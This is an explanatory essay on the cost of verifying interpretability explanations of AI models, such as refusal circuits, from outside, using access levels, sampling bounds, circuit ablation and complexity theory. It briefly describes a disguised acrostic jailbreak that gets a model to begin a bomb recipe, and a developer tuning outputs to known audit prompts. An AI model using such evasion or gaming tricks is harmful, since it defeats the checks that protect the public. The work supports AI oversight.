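# The cost of verifying explanations of AI models from outside, and whether it can depend on the explanation instead of the model

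## What does it mean for an outsider to verify an explanation?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how the model produces its outputs. It may list the words in a prompt that mattered most, the internal values that carried the information, or the components that produced the output. Developers of large language models publish such accounts, but most people with a reason to rely on them, such as regulators, insurers, and rival laboratories, cannot inspect the model's internals. Verifying an explanation from outside means finding good grounds to accept or reject it without that access. The subject draws on interpretability research, which produces the explanations, and on cryptography, which has methods for convincing someone that the result of a computation is correct without making them repeat it.

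In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave an account of this kind for refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of their employer, Anthropic. One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed, and Claude declines. On their account, internal features that respond to particular dangers feed into features that respond to harmful requests in general, and these trigger the refusal. They repeated the analysis on 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals.

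Suppose an auditor has the paper and ordinary paid access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no access to the model's internals. A regulator asks whether the model's refusals work the way the paper describes. The auditor first has to establish what the paper claims.

### Models, explanations and the two parties

A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The number of weights, N, is the model's size. Some models use only part of their weights, called the "active" parameters, for each token (a word or word fragment). Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

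A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For example, Claude refuses to write an advertisement for bleach and ammonia together but will write one for either alone. Deleting "and ammonia" from the prompt therefore removes the refusal, so an attribution method that works by deletion gives those words a high score.

"Feature" can also mean something inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a model's activations into a long list of numbers, one for each feature and nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) picks out refusal features by comparing how often each feature is active (nonzero) on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered.

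A circuit is a small part of a network that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues drew a circuit for this in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. They tested the circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network to see whether its behaviour changes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered Sacramento.

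They found these circuits by training a more interpretable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original and tracing the steps in the replacement, rather than by reading the circuits directly off the weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe this method in *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. It does not reproduce the original's activations exactly, so the resulting graphs also contain "error nodes", which represent the difference and which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call the graphs hypotheses about the model, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

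An explanation E has length |E|, which is usually far smaller than N, though how much smaller depends on what one counts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of refusal in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selects 25,395 of 126,976 eligible channels (single outputs of one type of layer) for each category of harm. A list of these channels has one entry for about every 315,000 parameters in the model. But thousands of weights feed each channel, and a circuit that includes a fifth of the eligible channels is not very small.

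The prover (here Anthropic) holds the weights and makes the claim, and the verifier (here the outside auditor) checks it.

### Three claims in one

"Refusals work this way" can mean at least three things, which require different checks. Let M(x) be a measured behaviour of the model on input x, such as the probability that it refuses, and let E(x) be the explanation's prediction for the same input.

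**The procedure claim** is that a named method A, run on model M with settings s, returned explanation E, or A(M, s) = E. In the auditor's case, the claim is that Anthropic's tracing method, run on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the bleach prompt and these settings, produced this graph. The claim has to include the settings because they can change the result. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues switched off a group of "new sentence" features while the model was partway through answering a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. When they froze the attention patterns (which govern how information moves between words), the model mostly refused right away. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The procedure claim doesn't cover every part of the published explanation, because the researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand, and rerunning a program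 cannot confirm a label.

**The sampled faithfulness claim** is that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour up to a stated error on inputs drawn from a stated distribution D, that is, the average of |M(x) − E(x)| over x drawn from D is at most ε. The auditor might claim that on harmful prompts drawn at random from a named collection, the activity of those several dozen features predicts whether Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, with an average error of at most 5% (an invented figure). Lindsey and colleagues used their 200 prompts to find the features, which is different from scoring predictions on fresh prompts.

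**The worst-case claim** is that the explanation holds for every input in a stated domain: |M(x) − E(x)| ≤ ε for all x in the domain. In this example, the claim might be that on every harmful request below a certain length, the harmful-request features activate and the model refuses. The disguised request in the same paper is a counterexample. It hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words, and the model spells the word out and starts on a recipe before it refuses. When the model has just written "BOMB", the two most plausible refusal-related features reach only about 30% and 10% of their strength on an undisguised request.

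A true worst-case claim implies the sampled claim for any distribution over the same domain, but the sampled claim can hold when the worst-case claim is false. If an explanation breaks down on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 200 prompts will miss the breakdown about 98% of the time, and an attacker will look for that prompt. The procedure claim implies neither of the others, since a method can be run correctly and still give a poor account of the model. So an auditor can verify a claim about an explanation without knowing whether the explanation is good.

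Evaluators have begun to ask for claims that can be checked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that external assessments focus on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. This works only if developers say which kind of claim they are making.

### Why the weights stay inside, and what that hides

The simplest check would be for Anthropic to hand over the weights. Developers of the most capable models mostly refuse to do this, for serious reasons. Anyone with the weights has a copy of the product, without reliable safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning (further training) on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report on a May 2026 workshop about verifying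 AI development, gives commercial and national-security reasons for keeping weights secret. It also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public early that year for fear of its use in cyberattacks, a precaution that theft of the weights would have defeated.

Smaller disclosures can also reveal information about a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out details of its architecture. They also warn that access to activations and to gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model) makes it easier to recover parameters.

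Most outsiders have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. An auditor checking the explanation of the refusal circuit can count refusals, but many different internal mechanisms could produce the same count. The auditor cannot even compute what the explanation predicts for a new prompt, because the prediction depends on feature activations that the interface does not show. Nor can the auditor suppress the harmful-request features to see whether the model then complies. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test prompts can also adjust the model's outputs on those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations that an outsider builds from inputs and outputs alone are unreliable too, because an adversary can exploit the methods that produce them to make a harmful decision look innocent.

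Casper and colleagues sorted access into levels, which the table applies to the refusal circuit.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do about the refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Count refusals, delete words from prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations | Measure how far each deletion shifts the odds, inspect features where activations are visible |
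| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of it | Rerun the method, ablate the features |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents, internal results | Read how the developer chose prompts and settings |

When they wrote, most publicly known external audits had gone no further than the first row. They also quote Google telling European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing, and they call this claim unsubstantiated. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access permit substantially more scrutiny. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes the same case for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and matches techniques to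 the access they need. Sparse autoencoders need the activations of at least one layer, and circuit-level work needs more comprehensive access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that third-party access still depended on the developer's discretion and was often black-box only. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They also mention that OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results; METR had to take this on trust.

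In autumn 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is still using the model internally. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

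Embedded evaluators help, but while METR's staff may get to look inside, everyone else still has to trust METR and rely on what it is allowed to publish. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it does not seek approval over full reports. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Even de facto white-box access leaves a similar gap, because the auditor's experiments run on the developer's servers. The auditor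 must either trust that the servers ran the right model or verify it, for example with a secure enclave or a cryptographic proof.

### Can an open model stand in for the closed one?

The auditor cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals but can inspect Llama's, where researchers have already mapped a refusal circuit. Studying Llama would be enough if models that behave alike also work alike internally.

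In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this on eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. The Llama and Qwen models have public weights, but outsiders can use the GPT and Gemini models only through an interface. The main experiment used 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. For each question, they recorded each model's log-odds ℓ, which is the log-probability of one answer minus the log-probability of the other. Then they deleted one sentence at a time, for a total of 27,516 deletions, and recorded the change Δℓ. This change is a feature attribution, a measure of how much the sentence mattered to the answer. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

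Across all pairs, the median r² was .718 for predictions and .451 for attributions. For pairs with an open surrogate and a closed target, which are the ones an auditor would care about, the medians were .669 and .404, and the best pair reached only .555 on attributions. Shuffled attributions gave .175. Repeated measurements gave at least .913, so noise alone does not explain the shortfall.

Where the weights were available, the study could also look at the cause. Let z be the model's internal representation at the last layer, Δz the amount by which a deletion moves it, and v the direction that separates the two answers. Then

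Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v).

For a given model and task, ‖v‖ is fixed, so an attribution depends on how far the deletion moves the representation and whether that movement is towards an answer. Models differ in the direction of this movement but not much in its distance.

| Median agreement between models (r², BoolQ) | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | .718 | .719 |
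| Attributions | .451 | .168 |
| Size of the internal shift | .843 | .538 |
| Direction of the shift relative to the answer | .201 | .019 |
| Average attention | .904 | .801 |

The attention row shows that attention patterns are nearly the same from model to model. This should not reassure readers, because the patterns predict almost nothing about which sentences matter to the answer (median r² of .002).

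Chlenski and colleagues qualify the gap between predictions and attributions. Much of the .718 reflects models agreeing on which answer is right. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", median agreement is .498 for predictions and .428 for attributions; among those whose answer is "false", it is .407 and .429. The order also reverses when both models answer correctly, though the prompts in that comparison are selected by outcome and the study offers it only as a diagnostic. So "models agree on the answer and disagree on why" is too strong as a general law. The level of attribution agreement matters more to an auditor than the gap, and that level is mediocre.

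An average like this hides good cases. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, correctly identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time on the third of prompts where support for the answer from a single sentence was strongest. On those prompts, a simple word-overlap rule scored 63% and chance was 29%. On the remaining prompts, the surrogate was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help distinguish good cases from bad ones.

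The study did not test circuits. It deleted pieces of input in multiple-choice tasks, and it warns that such deletions may not suit circuit-level claims. Still, a circuit is a more detailed claim than an attribution, so it would be surprising if it transferred better. The study also had to leave out the Claude family because Claude's interface does not show probabilities, so the auditor of Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot measure how good a stand-in Llama would be.

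### What a check costs

So the evidence has to come from the prover. For now, we use "proof" loosely to mean whatever the prover sends to support a claim. Three quantities describe any scheme: the computation the prover does to produce the proof, the computation the verifier does to check it, and the length of the proof.

Handing over the weights takes the prover almost no computation, but the proof is N numbers long and the verifier has to run the whole model. A bare attestation, like the one METR received, is short and takes little work on either side, but it gives the verifier nothing to check. Cryptographic proofs typically require a lot of computation from the prover and little from the verifier. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) included among its open questions for researchers which properties of a model such proofs can establish, beyond the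 fact that a computation ran correctly. For explanations, the hope is that the prover can do all the work that grows with N, leaving the verifier with a proof whose length and checking time grow only with |E|.

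## How does the cost of checking grow with the model?

To see how much compute such a proof would save, suppose instead that the auditor has the weights and checks the explanation alone. The total compute is then the compute for one run of the model multiplied by the number of inputs and the number of runs per input. The compute for one run rises with the size of the model. The number of inputs depends mostly on which claim the auditor is checking, and the number of runs per input depends on how many components the auditor tests one at a time.

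### A random sample of inputs

For each token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. This is two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, so a run over T tokens takes about 2 × (active parameters) × T FLOP. This rule of thumb leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which matters for very long inputs but adds little at 1,024 tokens, the length used below.

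The sampled faithfulness claim needs a number of inputs that the auditor can work out in advance. Let X be the explanation's error |M(x) − E(x)| on a prompt x. For probabilities of refusal, X lies between 0 and 1. The auditor draws n prompts independently from the distribution D and averages X over them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that the measured average misses the true one by e or more:

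P(|measured − true| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

An auditor who accepts a failure probability of d sets the right-hand side equal to d and solves for n:

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

With e = 0.02 and d = 0.01, this gives 5.298 / 0.0008, or 6,623 prompts after rounding up. The formula includes neither the size of the model nor the length of the explanation. In the invented example, where a refusal explanation is claimed to have an average error of at most 5%, the auditor would accept the claim if the measured average were 3% or less.

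Increasing precision takes many more prompts than increasing confidence. Halving e to 0.01 quadruples the sample from 6,623 prompts to 26,492, while cutting the failure probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000 less than doubles it, to 12,380. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws the prompts after the developer has settled on the explanation, since otherwise the developer could fit the explanation to them. Even then, a sample of 6,623 has about an even chance of missing a breakdown that affects one prompt in 10,000. Raising the chance of catching it to 99% takes about 46,000 prompts.

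At 1,024 tokens each, 6,623 prompts come to 6.8 million tokens. Running them takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a model with 17 billion active parameters, and about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a dense model with 70 billion parameters, where every parameter is active for every token. At an assumed but realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one data-centre accelerator would take about ten minutes for the first model and forty for the second. The compute needed grows in proportion to the active parameters, but it is small enough that anyone who holds the weights can run the prompts.

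### One component at a time

A circuit is also a claim about what happens inside the model, and testing it takes extra runs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated a search for circuits that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges carry information from one component to another.

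One test case for ACDC was GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, which completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Each prompt has a corrupted partner that doesn't rule out any two-digit ending. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along it with the value from the corrupted prompt, runs the model again, and measures how much the output probabilities have changed. It measures this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. It kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

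Checking each edge requires a separate forward pass, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, and the number of edges grows faster than the number of components. If every component can read from every earlier one, doubling the components roughly quadruples the edges. A hypothetical but realistic model with 80 layers, each containing 64 attention heads and one further block, would have 5,200 components and more than 13 million edges.

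The table covers several checks on the sample of 6,623 prompts. It uses GPT-2 Small's count of 32,000 edges for both models, which is far too few for models of this size.

| Check | Runs per prompt | FLOP, 17 billion active parameters | FLOP, 70 billion (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's output with a prediction | 1 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ablate everything outside the circuit at once | 3 | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
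| Estimate the effect of every edge from gradients | about 4 | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ablate each of the circuit's 68 edges | 70 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ablate each of 32,000 edges | about 32,000 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²² |

At the assumed rate, ablating all 32,000 edges in the smaller model would take one accelerator seven months. Ablating 13 million edges in the 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly a thousand years. In practice, researchers use fewer prompts or estimate the effects.

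Much of this compute goes into finding the circuit, and an auditor who receives a finished circuit can skip that search. The developer had to try thousands of edges that turned out not to matter. The auditor can replace everything outside the circuit in a single run and check whether the circuit still gives the model's answer. The table counts three runs because the auditor also needs the model's ordinary output and its activations on the corrupted prompt. If the auditor also wants to know whether each listed edge matters, the number of runs grows with the 68 edges in the explanation. So the number of runs, one of the three factors, can already depend on |E|, but each run still takes compute on the order of N.

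The procedure claim is the exception, because the auditor has to run the whole ACDC search to confirm that it returned this circuit. The settings matter here too. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to carry out known algorithms. It did poorly when they replaced values with ones from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead.

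### What gradients save, and what they lose

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and original values by the slope of the output measure with respect to that value. One backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, computes the slopes for the entire model. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), finding a circuit this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes the version for edges, which scores all of them and keeps the top k.

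Estimates based on the slope can be wrong because a slope describes small changes and an ablation is usually a large one. Suppose a component outputs zero until its input passes 1, and its output then rises by the same amount as the input. If the original input is 0.5 and the corrupted one is 3, the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 0.5 is zero, but the true effect is 2.

The method can also fail because of the measure used. The KL divergence that ACDC uses is zero, its minimum, when the unablated model is compared with itself, so every slope at that point is zero and every edge gets the same score. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids this by using task-specific measures, such as the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. Later variants apply the patches partially, in several steps, and average the slopes, which gives more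 faithful circuits but needs additional passes. An auditor could reasonably use gradients to decide which edges to ablate, but a real ablation is better evidence for a disputed claim.

### Every input

The obvious way to check a worst-case claim is to try every input in the domain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOP (1.4 × 10¹⁴). They chose four numbers because longer inputs would have made the exhaustive check infeasible. Each additional number multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Gross and colleagues also found ways to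 use an explanation of their transformer to avoid most of the work of the exhaustive check, though the resulting guarantee is weaker.

Another approach is to reason about whole regions of inputs. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

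There is probably no general way around this growth. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Here a solution is an input that violates the property. A critic who has found such an input can refute a worst-case claim by running the model once on it, but a developer whose claim is true may have no comparably short proof.

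Verification can be hard in the worst case and still succeed on particular networks. Katz and colleagues developed an algorithm that delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off, and can often skip the decision. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and proved several properties, including that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

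In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied such verification to circuits. They joined the network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input, then used a verification program to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in a small neighbourhood around each of a set of images. They searched for a circuit greedily, as ACDC does, removing components as long as the check still passed. For comparison, they also ran the search with a check that only samples inputs, then tested whether the resulting circuits held throughout the neighbourhoods. Each search covered 100 batches of images.

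| Image dataset | Time, sampled check | Time, verified check | Sampled circuits that held everywhere | Circuit size, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 |

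All of the verified circuits agreed with the network throughout the neighbourhood being checked, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the neighbourhood, although they had agreed with the network on the sampled inputs. Verification took between about 2,000 and 18,000 times as much computing time as sampling, on networks that are tiny compared with a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models. They also checked only small neighbourhoods around some images, which are much easier to verify than every harmful request below a certain length.

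### Finding the best circuit

Finding a small circuit can be hard even when the auditor cares about only one input. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of transformers. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network on its own. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons is NP-complete for a single input. For all inputs together, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is believed to be harder, because the search for a circuit now contains a search for counterexamples. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and approximate versions are hard too.

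An auditor can check whether a given circuit is sufficient on a given input by running the network and the circuit once each, without knowing how the developer found the circuit. Checking the circuit on all inputs is a verification problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied. Checking a claim that no smaller circuit exists still requires a search, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller candidate.

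Hadad and colleagues give an example of a circuit that looks minimal but isn't. Their toy network combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or, under which two equal values cancel. One component outputs x₂, which is also the network's final answer, and two others output x₁. The circuit made of these three is faithful because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any single component breaks it. Removing both x₁ components, however, leaves a faithful circuit with one component, which a search that tries one removal at a time will never find.

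Weaker claims take fewer checks. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that is faithful and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. A binary search finds one with on the order of log |G| faithfulness checks, where |G| is the number of components. Hadad and colleagues show that finding a circuit in which removing any single component breaks the behaviour takes on the order of |G|² checks. For 32,000 components, that is roughly 15 checks compared with a billion. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it often produces interesting results and why those results vary so much from task to task.

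Feature attributions have similar problems. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard it is to answer questions about the inputs of multi-layer perceptrons and of simpler models. One question is which small set of input features determines the output, whatever values the other features take. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened these results by proving that this question is hard to answer even for a network with one hidden layer.

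These theorems are about the worst network anyone could construct. Trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The worst case is a realistic concern for an auditor, because a developer with something to hide can choose the network.

### Why a checker cannot skip weights

Every check described above runs the model, which requires reading its weights. A checker that reads only some of them may accept a false explanation. Suppose a checker accepts an explanation of model M after reading every weight except one, w. Let M′ be a copy of M in which only w has a different value. The checker reads the same numbers from M′, so it also accepts the explanation for M′, even if the explanation is true of M and false of M′.

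A single weight can greatly change a model's output. If an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 input values, someone who has read 999 of the weights can't put any limit on the output, since the last one might be enormous. Reading a random subset of the weights doesn't help much. A checker who reads a random 90% of them has a 10% chance of missing any particular weight, and has to read 99% of them to catch one altered weight with 99% probability. A direct check of a model with N weights therefore has to read at least on the order of N of them.

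The argument covers only weights that can affect the truth of the claim. Some weights may have no effect because they feed a component that is never active in the domain, but the checker has to read other weights to establish that. In a model that activates only some of its weights for each token, a sampled check depends only on the weights that the sampled tokens use, which over 6.8 million tokens will probably be nearly all of the model's weights.

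The resulting minimum is also very low. Reading each of a dense model's N weights once takes N steps, while running 6,623 prompts of 1,024 tokens takes about 13.6 million times N. So a check could take far fewer steps than the sampled one and still grow in proportion to the model. To avoid that growth, the verifier needs help from someone who has read the weights. The prover is in the best position to help, but the verifier doesn't trust the prover.

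### Checking with queries alone

An auditor with ordinary paid access can't read the model's weights. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such an auditor needs. In its example, a company screens job applicants with a model and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation. A group of applicants, or a regulator, pools these and looks for contradictions.

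In their framework, an explanation for a person x consists of a region Rₓ around x and a simple rule gₓ that is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For example, the rule might be that f rejects everyone whose age and income fall within certain ranges. The local loss at x is the fraction of people in Rₓ for whom gₓ gives a different decision from f. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and tries to estimate the share of people whose local loss is at least γ. The auditor sees only n people drawn at random, with their decisions and explanations.

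What matters is the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any region contains. If a region contains one person in a million, a sample of a thousand people will almost certainly include nobody else from that region, and the rule could be made up. Let t be the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the final estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method and almost any distribution of people, there are a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time whenever

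n ≤ c₀ / (t · λ^(1 − c₁t)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants, t is below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3. For small t this means that the data must grow roughly as 1/λ. They also give an auditing method that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

In high dimensions, λ can be very small. The paper's example places the data on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule. In m dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−m) of the data. That fraction is less than one in a billion with 20 dimensions and less than 10⁻⁴⁷ with 100, which is too small for any auditor to collect enough data.

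The spheres are a constructed case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are similarly local, because a heat map for one photograph would hardly help predict the model's decision on another, but they did not measure this. They expect some explanations for low-dimensional tabular data to be auditable. Their auditor is also more passive than a customer who can send prompts. If an auditor can generate realistic inputs inside Rₓ and query the model on them, Hoeffding's inequality applies within the region, and a few thousand queries are enough to estimate the local loss. This may be feasible when the region consists of versions of one prompt with some words deleted. It is harder when the inputs must resemble a population of job applicants that the auditor can't sample at will.

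These bounds don't depend on N. However large the model is, the number of queries an outsider needs depends on how complex the inputs are and how narrowly the explanation applies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in some other way. The test doesn't apply to circuits, since claims about a circuit concern activations that the auditor never sees.

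### Does the explanation grow too?

If |E| grew in proportion to N, a verifier whose work depended only on |E| would still have more to do as models grew. Published examples don't settle whether |E| grows this way. ACDC's circuit for comparing years contains 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. The refusal circuits that *C-ΔΘ* selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each contain 20% of the eligible channels. The Llama model is about 65 times as large as GPT-2 Small, and its circuit list, with 25,395 entries, is about 370 times as long.

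These two studies don't establish how circuit size grows with model size, because they count different things and explain different behaviours. The Llama list also has the same length for each category of harm, exactly a fifth of the eligible channels, rounded down, which suggests a fixed cut-off at 20%. A circuit chosen by such a rule grows with the number of channels, whether or not the behaviour needs the additional ones. A fair test would use one method to explain one behaviour in several sizes of model from the same family, and count how many components each circuit needs to meet the same standard of faithfulness.

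The length of an explanation that uses learned features depends on whether we count the dictionary of features. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools need large dictionaries because of superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as packing many features into a limited number of dimensions. To detect a feature, the encoder needs one weight for each number in its input activations. Anthropic hasn't published the width of these activations for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but if it were 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, an encoder for the replacement model's 30 million features would have about 120 billion weights. An explanation that included all of them could be longer than the model.

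But checking a claim about a few features doesn't require the entire dictionary. Suppose the refusal explanation uses 50 features, and the encoder computes each one independently. Then the auditor needs 50 rows of 4,096 weights, or about 205,000 numbers. The rows get longer as models get wider, but more slowly than N grows. The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so if depth and width grow together, a model a thousand times larger is only about ten times wider, and an explanation with the same number of features is about ten times as long. Larger models may well need more features to explain the same behaviour, which would make the explanation longer than this estimate.

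## Can a short explanation serve as a short proof?

Someone who knows how a model computes its answers may be able to check them without running every case. Gross and colleagues tried this on their transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They used an explanation to prove that it is right on at least 95% of inputs. The proof took about 2²⁵ FLOP, roughly four million times less than the 2⁴⁷ FLOP of the exhaustive check.

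They trained 151 copies of the model from random starting points so that the result wouldn't depend on one convenient set of weights. Each copy has 8,320 weights and a single layer with one attention head. On average, the copies answer correctly on 99.92% of inputs, the figure a perfect proof would reach.

### A calculation and an argument

Each of their proofs shows that a model's accuracy is at least some number b, and each has two parts. The first is a calculation, C, which takes the model's weights and returns b. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that C never returns too high a number:

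C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′, for every model M′ with this architecture.

The proof consists of Q and a record of running C on the model. Q is short and is the same for every model, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of operations in C. If C always returns zero, it is valid and very short but useless. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes 2⁴⁷ FLOP. The researchers built 102 versions of C, most of them variants of one design, and ran them on all 151 models.

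The explanation guides the design of C, but nobody has to believe it, because Q covers every possible set of weights, including those of a model that finds the maximum in an entirely different way. For such a model, C would return a low number, which would be a weak guarantee but still a true one. So a developer can't obtain a false guarantee by offering a false explanation. An auditor can check Q once and then reuse C on any model with the same architecture.

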